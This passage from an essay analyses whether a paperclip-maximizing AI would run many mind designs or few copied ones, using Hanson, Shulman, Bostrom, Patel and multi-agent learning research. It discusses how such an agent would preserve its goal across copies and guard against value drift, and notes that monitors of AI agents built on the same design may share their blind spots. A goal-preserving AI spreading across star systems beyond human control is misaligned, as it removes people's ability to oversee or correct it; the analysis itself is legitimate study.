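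A controller that deliberately allows different designs, and makes sure that they all keep the goal, is a better case for variety than rogue machines. Rogue machines would add to the variety of minds in the agent's territory, but they wouldn't be doing the agent's thinking, just as gut bacteria don't do a person's thinking.

One reader of Chlipala's essay pointed out that the original agent would have to give its descendants a goal that survived every unexpected circumstance. That would be difficult. Each new design is another chance to get the goal wrong, so a cautious agent has a reason to keep using a design it already trusts. Orders sent to distant machines would also arrive too late, so the agent has to build supervision into the machines themselves.

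The agent could guard against copying errors with cryptographic signatures, a defence mentioned by the reader who doubted that evolution would take over. A signature is a number calculated from a program and a secret key, and changing even one bit of the program makes the signature invalid. If every machine built only from programs with valid signatures, almost no errors would get through. But a region couldn't use its own improvements unless it had a key or waited for a key holder to approve them.

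Formal verification, Chlipala's field, may offer a more flexible check. Its researchers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Elsewhere on his blog, Chlipala describes AI agents that don't trust one another but can share new parts of their minds, because each part comes with a proof that the recipient can check. A maximizer could let every region redesign its minds freely, as long as each new design came with a proof that it would still pursue paperclips.

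This would make design variety much safer, but only if the specification were correct. Chlipala notes that writing a specification isn't obviously easier than building the system it describes, though he thinks there are ways to avoid the most dangerous mistakes. A specification of "pursues paperclips" that worked for any mind in any surroundings would be unusually hard to write.

### Do local conditions require new designs?

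An agent could also adapt to local conditions without changing its design. It could send the same mind everywhere, give each copy instructions for its region, and let the copy remember what happens there. Copies sent to regions with more exploding stars would get more detailed instructions about them. Current language models work a little like this, since one set of weights can translate a letter or write a program depending on its instructions.

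Chlipala would presumably answer that carrying unused abilities is wasteful. How wasteful depends on the ability. Storing an unused ability takes up some memory, but running a large, versatile mind for simple decisions uses extra energy each time. Trimming therefore looks most worthwhile for minds that mostly make routine decisions. It is unclear whether the savings would exceed the resources needed to design and test the specialized minds.

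Even widespread trimming might produce less variety than it seems to. Suppose the agent has a common core and 20 optional parts, and each region keeps only the parts it needs. More than a million combinations are possible. A measure that accounted for similarity could give a much lower number than a simple count of these designs, because they would all share the same core and draw on the same 20 parts.

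The number of designs also depends on how many kinds of surroundings there are. There may be far fewer kinds than places, since even distant galaxies can present the same problems. If 10²¹ stars had only a thousand relevantly different kinds of surroundings, fitting minds to them would yield a thousand designs, each suited to an average of 10¹⁸ stars.

### How long the threats would last

If the agent keeps varied minds only to deal with threats, it will stop needing them when the threats stop. Natural hazards are likely to become less surprising over time. The first star that explodes in an unfamiliar way may call for flexible intelligence, but once the agent understands what happened, it can send every region instructions for the next one. An intelligent enemy, by contrast, can adapt to the agent's defences. Chlipala's argument is therefore strongest for a maximizer with rivals, but many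 descriptions of paperclip maximizers assume there are none.

Chlipala can reply that the agent would never be certain that it had no rivals. Even a small doubt could justify a lot of preparation, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10²¹ stars is an expected loss of 10¹⁵ stars. Whether that preparation included creating different kinds of minds would depend on how much they improved the agent's defences.

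The need for defence also depends on what the agent is maximizing. If it wants paperclips to go on existing, it has to guard them for as long as anything might destroy them, but if it only wants to have made as many as possible, it can abandon the finished ones and guard the matter it hasn't used yet. In *The Last Paperclip*, the surviving probes compare how many paperclips they have made, and the last probe eventually takes itself apart to make a few more, leaving the rest unguarded.

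### What identical twins show

Chlipala anticipates the objection that minds with the same fundamental goal aren't different individuals. He replies that we regard identical twins as distinct people even if they would give the same answers to any reasonable survey of their values. Twins separated at birth can also develop important differences in personality because their experiences differ. He adds that almost any two people share over 99.5% of their DNA, and nobody thinks this makes human individuality unimportant.

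This is a good reply to the objection, because two minds can want the same thing and still be two minds. But the number of individuals doesn't measure how varied they are, since a million exact duplicates would be a million individuals. The twins differ mainly because they have lived different lives, so the example shows content variety. If each twin picked up the habits of the people around them, they would have some cultural variety as well.

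The example doesn't establish design variety, because the twins started with nearly the same DNA. Whether their minds still count as one design as adults depends on how they learn, and human learning changes the connections in the brain. If the maximizer's copies stored their experiences in a separate memory, their weights would stay the same, and they would still share a design after a million years apart. If learning changed their weights, they could gradually become different designs without anyone planning it. The agent would have to decide whether to allow this, knowing that a mind that can change how it thinks might also change what it wants.

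## Why it might run a few designs in many copies

Once someone had trained a software mind for a job, they could copy it, skills included, as often as they had computers to run it on. Several writers on copyable workers therefore expect a few excellent designs, each with an enormous number of copies doing many different jobs. They were mostly writing about economies and companies, so only some of their reasons apply to a lone agent with one goal.

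### Hanson's clans

The most detailed picture comes from *The Age of Em* by Robin Hanson (2016), an economist at George Mason University. An em, or brain emulation, is software that imitates the signals in a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before anyone understands brains well enough to redesign them, and he uses standard economics to work out what follows. A new copy starts with the same memories and habits as the em it was copied from, and then the two diverge.

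Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. A clan is roughly one design, since its members start from the same brain and differ mainly in small adjustments and in their experiences since being copied. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Suppose the top 1,000 clans make up 90% of all ems in equal shares, and a million small clans share the other 10%. The effective number of designs is then about 2,800, no matter how many trillions of ems there are. By the same measure, today's eight billion people would count as roughly eight billion designs.

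The concentration arises mainly because training one em and copying it takes far fewer resources than training each worker separately. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gives the example of training one em to be a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. He adds that employers would want low variance in productivity among workers but high variance among trainees. If trainees' productivity follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so doubling the spread doubles that trainee's lead. The employer copies only the best trainee, so the bad ones do little harm.

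Many copies would also be short-lived. A "spur" is a copy that an em makes at the start of a working day and that retires or ends by the close of it. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, often on tasks that last a subjective hour, and to cut costs by a factor of two or three. Much of the saving probably comes from spurs not needing rest, since an em that works twelve hours a day also needs hardware for the other twelve. The drawback is that a spur has no later workdays in which to use what it learned.

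A few designs could still fill many roles. Hanson expects em firms to have more specific jobs than ours, and teams to combine different thinking styles and sources of information. Employers would usually copy whole teams, and each new team would soon develop its own culture. Ems might still seem conformist to us. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of other long-established clans.

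The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson hadn't taken the selection far enough. On Econlib (2016), he asked why employers who copied only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans wouldn't choose the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, the 1,000 clans could all have much the same personality.

### One owner instead of a market

Hanson describes a competitive economy. He assumes rival clans and light regulation, and expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. He also relies on competition to eliminate less productive minds quickly. A maximizer pays no wages and has no rival firms inside it.

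Training a mind once and copying it many times would still be worthwhile after this change, because it saves computing power as well as money. Trying many trainees and copying the best would also still help. Short-lived copies would make sense for a single owner if minds get tired or otherwise work best when fresh. But a maximizer that wrote its own minds might build ones that never needed rest, and short-lived copies would then save little and waste whatever they learned.

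Some of Hanson's other reasons require many owners. He expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families, so clans would borrow money, accept liability and negotiate over jobs as units. He also expects large clans to discriminate against less common ones. A maximizer has nobody to borrow from or negotiate with. In another example, an em puts two spurs in a sealed "safe" that returns a single bit, to show a colleague that the em and the colleague would agree if they could share a secret. Two parts of a maximizer could usually share the secret directly.

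The figure of 1,000 doesn't apply to a maximizer either, because it describes a market in copies of human brains, which Hanson thinks could be usefully tweaked in only a limited number of ways. A maximizer able to write new minds might need only three designs, or it might have uses for three million. It would also have to compare its designs itself, because it would have no competitors to eliminate the worse ones.

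### Copies that share an aim

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considers what emulations could do if they didn't mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could regularly save an emulation's state and pick the one from when the emulation was working at its best. For each short task, the group would run a copy from that state, then delete it and give the hardware to another fresh copy. For a longer job, the group would let a copy learn the necessary background, save its new state and use that for the remaining subtasks. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

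He expects even more from experiments. The group could teach a million copies or alter their software, each in a different way, and use those that performed best as the template for the next generation. Most alterations would probably damage the mind, so this works only if the group can delete the failures and reuse their computing power. The group would briefly contain a million variants, and then nearly all its members would be copies of the best one.

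Shulman also gives an extreme example from war, in which a first strike would destroy an enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. This would be a disaster for people, but a superorganism could soon replace its members, so the losses would be like any other day's deletions.

Shulman has to argue that some humans would make suitable members. He suggests people who think they survive as long as a similar enough copy does, or who care more about a cause than about themselves. A maximizer wouldn't have this difficulty, because each copy would resist deletion only if it expected deletion to reduce the number of paperclips. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general, not only emulated humans, and compared the result to the social insects.

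The method also addresses the risk that a mind's goals may change as it learns. The group can test a saved state exhaustively, put it through staged situations and inspect its software. It then replaces each working copy with a fresh copy of that state before the working copy's values drift. Shulman imagines a government with enough of these trusted copies to assign one to every resident. A maximizer might assign them to its more experimental minds.

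Frequent resets would leave very little content variety, though. If a trillion copies restart from the same state every hour, no copy has more than an hour of experience that the others lack, whereas copies that ran for a million years could end up sharing almost no memories. Groups of short-lived copies would also have little chance to develop cultures, unless each copy left notes for its successors.

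In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a single central mind with only short-lived copies would innovate much less. Copies that had adapted to different tasks might be impossible to merge, and the mind that was best on average could be much worse at each task than the best mind for that task. Suppose there are three tasks, each with a specialist that scores 10 at its own task and 4 at the other two, and a generalist that scores 7 at all three. The generalist is the best choice if the owner can run only one design, since a specialist averages 6, but an owner who can run all three specialists gets a score of 10 at every task.

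So Hanson expects something between one mind and many different ones, with copies of a single intensely trained em doing all the work within each range of tasks. How wide each range is would depend on how much a specialist adds and how much effort it takes to build one.

Hanson also doubted that shared values would help as much as Shulman thought. Contracts and trade already achieve much of the same cooperation, and minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. The point about contracts matters less for a maximizer, which starts with one goal and only has to keep it, though that may be difficult. Hanson suspected that a mind's values can't always be stored separately from the rest of it, and that they may drift as different parts adapt to different circumstances. If so, an agent has another reason to limit how far its copies adapt.

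### Parts instead of whole minds

Hanson and Shulman both assume that the thing worth copying is a whole mind. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how whole minds might disappear. His scenario starts with uploads (emulations) competing for work. Researchers learn to isolate a mind's modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are more productive because they can work with more partners, so the standard spreads.

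Uploads then stop doing their own arithmetic and pay to use an arithmetic module when they need it. They do the same with language and eventually with decisions about their own lives. An upload that insists on doing everything itself is like someone who grows vegetables as a hobby, and more efficient uploads gradually outcompete it. Bostrom returned to the idea ten years later in *Superintelligence* (2014).

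This process could produce many kinds of part, such as modules that only translate between different standards. Connecting every pair of ten standards directly would take 45 kinds of translator. Routing all translation through one of the ten would take only nine, so a single owner would have good reason to impose a common standard.

Calling such a population a society would be odd, however many kinds of parts it had. An arithmetic module performs a function but has nothing like a life. Modules that plan a mining expedition together might work as a group for a minute, then split up for other tasks. Bostrom imagines a world full of structures more intricate than anything today that is still, in a sense, "uninhabited", because nobody in it is conscious or has a welfare that matters. He doesn't forecast such a world, but he thinks the possibility should make us less confident about evolution.

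Bostrom's uploads outsource because they have competitors, but a single owner could have the same incentive, since running only the module a task requires would often take less energy than running a complete mind. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could tax or ban outsourcing to protect the kinds of being that people value. A maximizer without rivals would already be a singleton, but it would have no reason to protect those beings because it wouldn't value them.

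Bostrom admits that standardization might hardly work. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the module that makes decisions. Whole minds would then remain the best unit. He also warns that recombining modules could have effects that nobody predicted. Choosing five modules from 200 kinds gives about 2.5 billion combinations, so an agent that had tested every module would have tested very little of what they might do together. A cautious agent might reuse a few combinations that it trusted, which would be much like Hanson's clans.

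### A firm with one leader everywhere

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AIs descended from today's language models. He gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

A company of this kind could copy its best engineer, or a small team whose members work well together, and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. It could also copy its leader. In Patel's example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally supervise 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every code change. The same judgment would then guide the whole company, and no manager would have conflicting private aims.

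Merging is the main difference between Patel's firm and Shulman's superorganism. Shulman's copies are short-lived, and what they learn is lost unless someone saves a new state. Patel expects a central mind to send out specialized copies and absorb what they learn, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. One copy's discovery would then benefit all of them. Hanson's doubt about merging applies here too. If merging did work well, the copies' beliefs and memories would keep growing more alike, and the copies would differ mostly in what they were doing at the moment.

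Patel expects specialized copies, such as a plumber and a physicist, to differ in skill but share most of the same facts. He thinks complex skills and practical know-how take up many of a model's parameters, or individual weights, while facts take up very few. He points out that Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, already contains more knowledge about particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. If a human-level mind needs a trillion parameters, general knowledge would use less than 1% of them. Patel compares this to the body, where every cell stores the complete DNA but uses only part of it. If he is right, even separate designs would overlap a good deal.

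Patel doubts that one firm would necessarily take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need some outside check, which profits and losses provide. A maximizer could check its plans by counting paperclips, but in a million-year project the count would come late and wouldn't show which decisions had helped. Patel suggests that a firm might treat its departments as competitors and give more computing power to those that performed better. A maximizer could do the same with departments that shared one design, as long as they tried different plans.

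### Thousands of copies at work today

AI companies already run their models in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. These agents could all be doing different work but share only a few designs.

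The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a smaller demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents worked in parallel on one AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. After about 800 combined hours and roughly $18,000 in computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents could divide up the search and learn from one another without having nine different designs, though nine different models might have done better or worse.

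### Shared blind spots and a reserve of other designs

The main objection to using many copies is that they all have the same blind spots. Suppose a proof-finding design tends to miss the case in which a number is zero. If copies of that design check the proof, they will probably miss it too, even if there are a thousand of them. Extra copies are good at catching random slips but much worse at catching mistakes that come from the design.

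Copying the leader could make this worse. A manager's false belief usually misleads one department, but in Patel's firm it would reach every department at once. Supervision has a similar weakness. Mint reports that a monitor checks all the actions of Anthropic's agents before they take effect and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A monitor built on the same design as the agents might approve the mistakes they were prone to make.

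A single owner could respond by keeping other designs in reserve. Storage would probably not be a problem, since Hanson expects that even poor ems could afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their own time. But a stored design adds nothing to design variety until the agent runs it, so an agent with a billion designs in storage could still do all its thinking with four.

An archive of a mind's earlier states would help if the mind had recently picked up a bad habit, but not if the habit had been there from the start. To catch a habit like that, the agent would need designs with different training or principles, and it would have to make sure each one kept the goal. It would also have to keep some of them running instead of storing them all until something went wrong, because a mind with a blind spot may not know when it needs help.

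So the agent would have to keep some of the reserve running. Suppose it ran a trillion copies of its main design and 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 others. It would then be running 1,001 designs, but the effective number would be about 1.00002. Only one mind in a million would have a different design from the main one, but there would still be a million such minds, enough to check a lot of important decisions.

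If copies of the main design judged the outsiders' warnings, they could reject a correct one for the same reason they had missed the problem. The agent could settle some of these disputes by experiment, for instance by building one factory each way and counting the paperclips. But it couldn't test a plan that it could try only once, so it would have to decide beforehand how many outsiders must object to stop such a plan.

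## Does specialization pay when minds can be copied?

Employers can't copy a trained worker, so economists' explanations of why people divide up work have usually assumed that each worker has to learn separately. Some of these explanations depend on that assumption, but others would also apply to copied minds.

In the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith credits the division of labour with the greatest improvement in what workers can produce (Econlib, *Of the Division of Labor*). His main example is a pin factory. He gives three reasons (reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare): workers get better at a job by doing only that job, they don't lose time moving from one kind of work to another, and they gain machines that let one person do the work of many.

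### Which of Smith's gains survive copying

Of the gains from specialization, copying reduces the gain in skill most. Every human surgeon has to spend years learning surgery from scratch, but a software mind that had learned it could then learn accountancy, and its copies would have both skills. People specialize partly because nobody lives long enough to learn every trade, but a maximizer could wait a thousand years for one mind to finish training. Dividing skills among different designs would still help if learning one job made a mind worse at another, or if a mind with many skills took more energy to run.

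Smith worried about switching between jobs partly because of its effect on character. In the text on Bibliomania, he claims that a worker who changes tools every half hour becomes "slothful and lazy". Software need not have this problem. It may still need time to load a different program or recall the details of a different job, but the agent can avoid most of that delay by keeping one copy on each job. The copies would then have different roles but the same design.

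The agent needs to invent each machine only once, because it can copy the plans as easily as it copies minds. But somebody still has to concentrate on a narrow problem long enough to see how a machine could help. There is some evidence that narrow jobs help AI systems improve. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market of language-model agents whose written instructions change in response to feedback. It reports that in one case study, agents with narrow jobs ended up with sharper instructions, because the same kinds of mistake kept coming up and a concrete rule could address each one. A generalist's instructions only got longer and more cautious. But a maximizer could get this benefit by giving different instructions to copies of one design.

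### Why people stop specializing

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, think that specialization is more often limited by the difficulty of getting specialists to work together than by the size of the market. Smith thought market size set the limit, since a village can't keep a full-time liver surgeon busy.

In their model, a product requires a great many tasks, and the slowest task determines how much the team produces. All workers start out identical. They divide their time between learning the skills for their tasks and doing the tasks, and in a team of n people each takes on 1/n of the tasks. The net output per person is

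y = a·n^θ − C(n)

Here, a depends on how much general knowledge the workers have, θ measures how much extra practice raises productivity, and C(n) is each member's share of the coordination costs. A team is at its best size when adding another specialist would raise costs and output by the same amount.

With the invented values a = 10, θ = 1/2 and C(n) = n/2, a person working alone produces 9.5. Each person produces 37.5 in a team of 25 and 50, the maximum, in a team of 100. In a team of 400, coordination uses up everything the members produce, so net output is zero.

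If productivity rises with the square root of learning time (θ = 1/2), workers do best to spend a third of their time learning, however large the team is. A member of a team of 100 spends that third on only a hundredth of the tasks, so each task gets 100 times as much learning time as it would from a person working alone. This makes the team member ten times as productive. The whole advantage comes from the fact that each person has to learn separately.

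Copying removes this advantage. One mind could learn all the tasks, and its copies could then do any of them with full skill without further learning. A hundred specialists would be no more productive than a hundred of these generalists, and the specialists would still have to coordinate. In this model, a maximizer has no reason to specialize once it has trained a good enough generalist.

Becker and Murphy note that more people combine economics with a law degree than with a medical degree, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment. A maximizer could train one mind in economics, law and medicine and copy it a trillion times, so the investment per copy would be small.

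A maximizer's copies would also be easier to coordinate than human workers. Becker and Murphy mention workers who shirk because they get only a small share of what the team produces, and specialists who hold out for a larger share because the others can't finish without them. They note that these problems are less common in families, because family members care about one another. Copies that all wanted only paperclips would have even less reason to shirk or hold out.

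Sharing a goal doesn't solve every coordination problem, though. Becker and Murphy point out that if pediatricians specialized in single diseases, parents would have to visit several, since they often don't know what is wrong with their child. Goodwill among the pediatricians wouldn't fix that. Similarly, in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams of language models that organized their own work lost time to communication, made conflicting changes and had to wait for slow members, much as networks of ordinary computers do.

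So copying lowers both the benefit of specializing and the coordination costs. If coordination costs fell by half in the invented example and nothing else changed, the best team size would grow from 100 members to 400. But if specializing had no benefit, the best team would have one member, however low the coordination costs were.

Becker and Murphy also expect specialization to increase as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15% of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote. For software, knowing everything is difficult because of the memory and energy it takes, so specialists are worth building only if they save enough of these. A maximizer therefore might not specialize to an extreme degree, even though it would know far more than any medical school teaches.

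### A break-even example

Suppose that an agent already has a general design that uses g units of energy per task. It could build a specialist that does one kind of task equally well for s units, but designing and testing the specialist would use F units. The specialist saves g − s units each time, so it pays for itself after

F / (g − s)

tasks. If F is 1,000,000, g is 10 and s is 8, the agent breaks even at 500,000 tasks. All these figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

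When a task is repeated often enough, even a tiny saving each time justifies a new design. If the agent had to do a task once at each of 10²¹ stars, a specialist that saved more than 10⁻¹⁵ of a unit per task would be worth building. This favours design variety, but the agent would use the same specialist at all 10²¹ stars, so that one design would have an enormous number of copies.

A slightly more elaborate version shows how the two effects combine. Let the agent divide its work equally among k designs, each of which handles a narrower range as k increases, and let the energy per task be 8 + 2/k. One design would then use 10 units per task, two would use 9, and a very large number would use just over 8. For T tasks, the total energy is

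kF + T(8 + 2/k)

which is smallest when k is the square root of 2T/F. With 500 billion tasks, the agent should build 1,000 designs and have each do 500 million tasks. With 5 × 10²¹ tasks, it should build 100 million designs and have each do 50 trillion. Every time the amount of work grows a hundredfold, the number of designs grows tenfold, and so does the number of tasks per design.

Neighbouring designs might be nearly identical, since each would handle only a slightly different range of tasks from the next, so a hundred million designs might provide less variety than the number suggests. The formula also assumes that dividing the work more finely always saves a little more, but the agent may run out of relevantly different tasks. And F has to include checking that each new design keeps the goal. If checking made designs a hundred times harder to build, the best number of designs would fall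 by a factor of ten.

### When a team gains from acting differently

The break-even example is about minds that use less energy. Robots on a team may also have reason to act differently from one another when they are all equally capable and efficient. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work out when this happens in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* They define the heterogeneity gain as the extra reward a team can earn by letting its members behave differently.

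In their basic setting, N agents each have one unit of effort to divide among M tasks. The whole team gets a single reward, calculated in two stages. First, an inner aggregator combines the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task. Then an outer aggregator combines the scores into the reward:

R = U(T₁, T₂, …, T_M)

T₁ is the score for the first task, and U is the outer aggregator. The heterogeneity gain is the highest reward the team can get when each agent chooses how to divide its effort, minus the highest it can get when all agents must divide their effort the same way.

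Two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the highest effort either agent puts into it, and the reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents split their effort equally, both scores are 1/2, so the reward is 1/2. If they both use any other split, one task scores below 1/2 and the reward is lower. But if one agent puts all its effort into the first task and the other puts all its effort into the second, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 1/2.

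The gain can be larger. With M tasks and at least as many agents, it is (M − 1)/M, or 0.99 for a hundred tasks. If agents can't split their effort, two agents who behave identically must choose the same task. The other task scores zero, so they get 0 instead of 1/2, and the gain rises to 1.

The gain from specialization disappears if efforts simply add up and agents can divide them freely, because two half-efforts on a task are as good as one full effort. Amir and colleagues give the example of colonels sending troops to several battlefields. If only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, it makes no difference which colonel sent them. But the colonels can do better by each concentrating on different battlefields if troops from different colonels fight badly together.

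### The curvature test

Amir and colleagues generalize these examples with a property called Schur-convexity. A function is Schur-convex if dividing a fixed total less evenly never lowers the function's value, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises it. The maximum is Schur-convex; for example, efforts of 1 and 0 have a higher maximum than efforts of 1/2 and 1/2. The minimum is Schur-concave, and the mean is both because it depends only on the total. A function is strictly Schur-convex or strictly Schur-concave if its value always changes when the division becomes more or less even.

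The paper's first theorem assumes that the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, which means a task's score rises when the same total effort is spread less evenly across agents. It also assumes that the outer aggregator rises whenever any task score rises. Under these assumptions, the team gains from having its agents act differently, unless every best way of acting identically puts all the agents on one task. The proof starts with identical agents who split their effort between tasks, then rearranges that effort so that individual agents concentrate on particular tasks. Each task gets the same total effort as before, but less evenly spread, so the scores rise.

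The exception matters in practice. Let each task's score be the sum of the squares of the two agents' efforts, and let the reward be the sum of the scores. Two agents who divide the tasks earn 1 + 1 = 2, but they would also earn 2 if both worked on the first task. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the scores, agents who divide the tasks still earn 2, but identical agents can earn only about 1.41. Square roots favour even scores, so neglecting a task lowers the reward.

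By the second theorem, specialization brings no gain if every inner aggregator is Schur-concave. The proof takes any division of labour and replaces each agent's effort on a task with the team's average for that task. This keeps the total effort on each task the same but spreads it evenly, so no score falls.

A third theorem applies only when the task scores always add up to the same amount. In that case, if the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, specialization brings no gain, because the team does best by putting everything into one task, and identical agents can do that.

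Becker and Murphy's workers fit this pattern well. A person who spends twice as long on one task more than doubles its output, because some of the extra time goes into learning, so concentrating effort raises output. The slowest task limits the team, so the reward is higher when scores are even across tasks. But if every worker already has a copy of all the skills, doubling the time spent on a task only doubles its output. Then it doesn't matter who does the work, and by the second theorem the heterogeneity gain is zero.

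The theorems also show why duplicated effort is wasted in research but not in manufacturing. Paperclips from different machines add up, but only the best effort on a discovery counts. If the agent needed several discoveries at once, for example to build a probe with no missing parts, the gain from dividing the work would be especially large.

### Different behaviour from identical networks

The theorems describe only what a team could achieve, so Amir and colleagues trained teams to see what their members would learn to do. They used reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and gradually favour the ones that earn more reward. They compared teams whose members had separate neural networks with teams whose members shared a single network.

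The first experiment was a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, run with every pairing of minimum, mean and maximum as the inner and outer aggregators. When each agent had to choose a single task, the gains matched the theory exactly. When agents could split their effort, the two pairings with a predicted gain of 0.75 produced about 0.69 and 0.72, and the others produced almost none.

Later experiments used simulated worlds with moving agents. In one, two agents had to reach two goals. When the reward required them to cover both, agents with a shared network tended to head for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. In a game of tag, two chasers rewarded only for catching both runners did much better with separate networks. The pattern also held in a football drill in which one agent dealt with the ball while the other blocked an opponent,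 although only part of the reward followed the theory.

When the best plan was for every agent to do the same thing, separate networks took longer than a shared network to learn it, and in a one-step game with eight agents they sometimes ended well behind. Amir and colleagues expect more training to close the gap. A shared network learns from every agent's experience at once, which is a practical reason for a maximizer to prefer one design.

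They also wrote a program that adjusts the reward to maximize the heterogeneity gain. It converged on a convex inner aggregator and a concave outer one, as the theory predicts, even when it started from the opposite combination.

The most useful experiment for this debate gave agents with a shared network a sensor that detected nearby teammates. As the sensor's range increased, the advantage of separate networks shrank and eventually vanished. The agents could see where the others were and go to different goals, even though they all followed the same policy. The agents in the one-step games observe nothing, so they cannot do this. Amir and colleagues note that adding an identifying number to each agent's observations can be enough to let identical networks behave differently.

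The heterogeneity gain is a reason to give minds different roles, and only sometimes a reason to give them different designs. A maximizer could assign the first problem to copy 1 and the second to copy 2. It would need different designs only if the copies couldn't tell which copy they were, or if one design couldn't do both jobs well.

### When extra generalists get in one another's way

Identical workers can also be wasteful when they need the same equipment. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams et al., 2025) contrasts the chefs in a fine restaurant, who each prepare one part of a meal, with fry cooks, who each make whole orders side by side. The fry cooks' method works well until they all need the same fryer at once.

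Mieczkowski and colleagues adapt Amdahl's law, a rule that computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a job will run on several processors. They divide a job into subtasks and estimate how much an extra worker would speed up each one, given the space and equipment. If subtask i takes up a share f(i) of the time and the extra worker speeds it up by a factor of s(i), the speed-up for the whole job is

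S = 1 / Σ (f(i) / s(i))

For instance, suppose 40% of the work in a kitchen is done at its only pot, and two cooks can do the rest without getting in each other's way. A second cook doubles the speed of the other 60% but doesn't speed up the work at the pot, so S is 1/(0.6/2 + 0.4/1), or about 1.43. With a second pot, S would be 2. The lower S is, the more the cooks should gain by specializing, perhaps with one filling the pot and the other serving.

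They tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two agents make soup in a small kitchen. They scored each pair's specialization from 0, when both agents did everything in the same proportions, to 1, when they had no actions in common. Across 3,200 kitchens, pairs specialized less where S was higher, with a correlation of about −0.49. A second set of kitchens, all the same size, gave a stronger correlation of −0.67. In those kitchens, the average score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

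If materials and space are plentiful, a maximizer could often give every generalist its own equipment and let them all work in parallel, much as it might run one factory design at a billion stars. It would have more reason to divide the work among specialists when they had to share something it couldn't easily duplicate, such as a telescope as wide as a planetary system.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also found specialization where it didn't help. They trained agents to make a three-onion soup and enlarged some of the kitchens with empty space, which didn't change the best strategy. In the version where agents could explore the extra space, the average specialization score rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents seem to have settled for narrow roles because these were easier to learn. So varied roles in a large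 system don't always mean that it is well organized, although a competent maximizer would have good reason to look for this mistake and correct it.

The formula leaves out the time workers lose switching tasks, the effort of coordinating a larger team, and differences in ability, all of which could change how much specialization is best. Copies of one mind fit the assumption of equal ability unusually well, at least until they start learning different things.

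### General and specialized systems so far

Current AI systems offer some evidence about whether specialized designs do better work. OpenAI compared three of its models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason through problems at length. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with extra training in programming and a procedure people had designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The third, o3, was a later general model without a hand-designed contest procedure.

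Specializing helped at first. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 reached a rating of 1673 and the specialized o1-ioi reached 2214. Then o3, a general-purpose model, reached 2724. On the Olympiad's 2024 problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, while o3 scored about 396, enough for a gold medal.

The specialist generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and chose which programs to submit. OpenAI's researchers found that o3 had learned its own way to check its work during training. It sometimes wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one. So the general model had learned a substitute for part of what people had built into the specialist.

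This comparison shows that a specialist can lose its advantage quickly when general models are improving, which the break-even formula ignores. If a new generalist used only 8 units per task, the specialist in the example would stop saving anything, whether or not it had reached 500,000 tasks. But o3 had much more training than o1, so the comparison isn't a fair test of specialization itself, and we can't tell from it what OpenAI would have got by spending the same computing power on a specialist.

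Procedures built for one contest also remained useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring a general model that anyone can download to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. They built the specialized part around the model and left the model unchanged. A maximizer could likewise build many different tools around one design.

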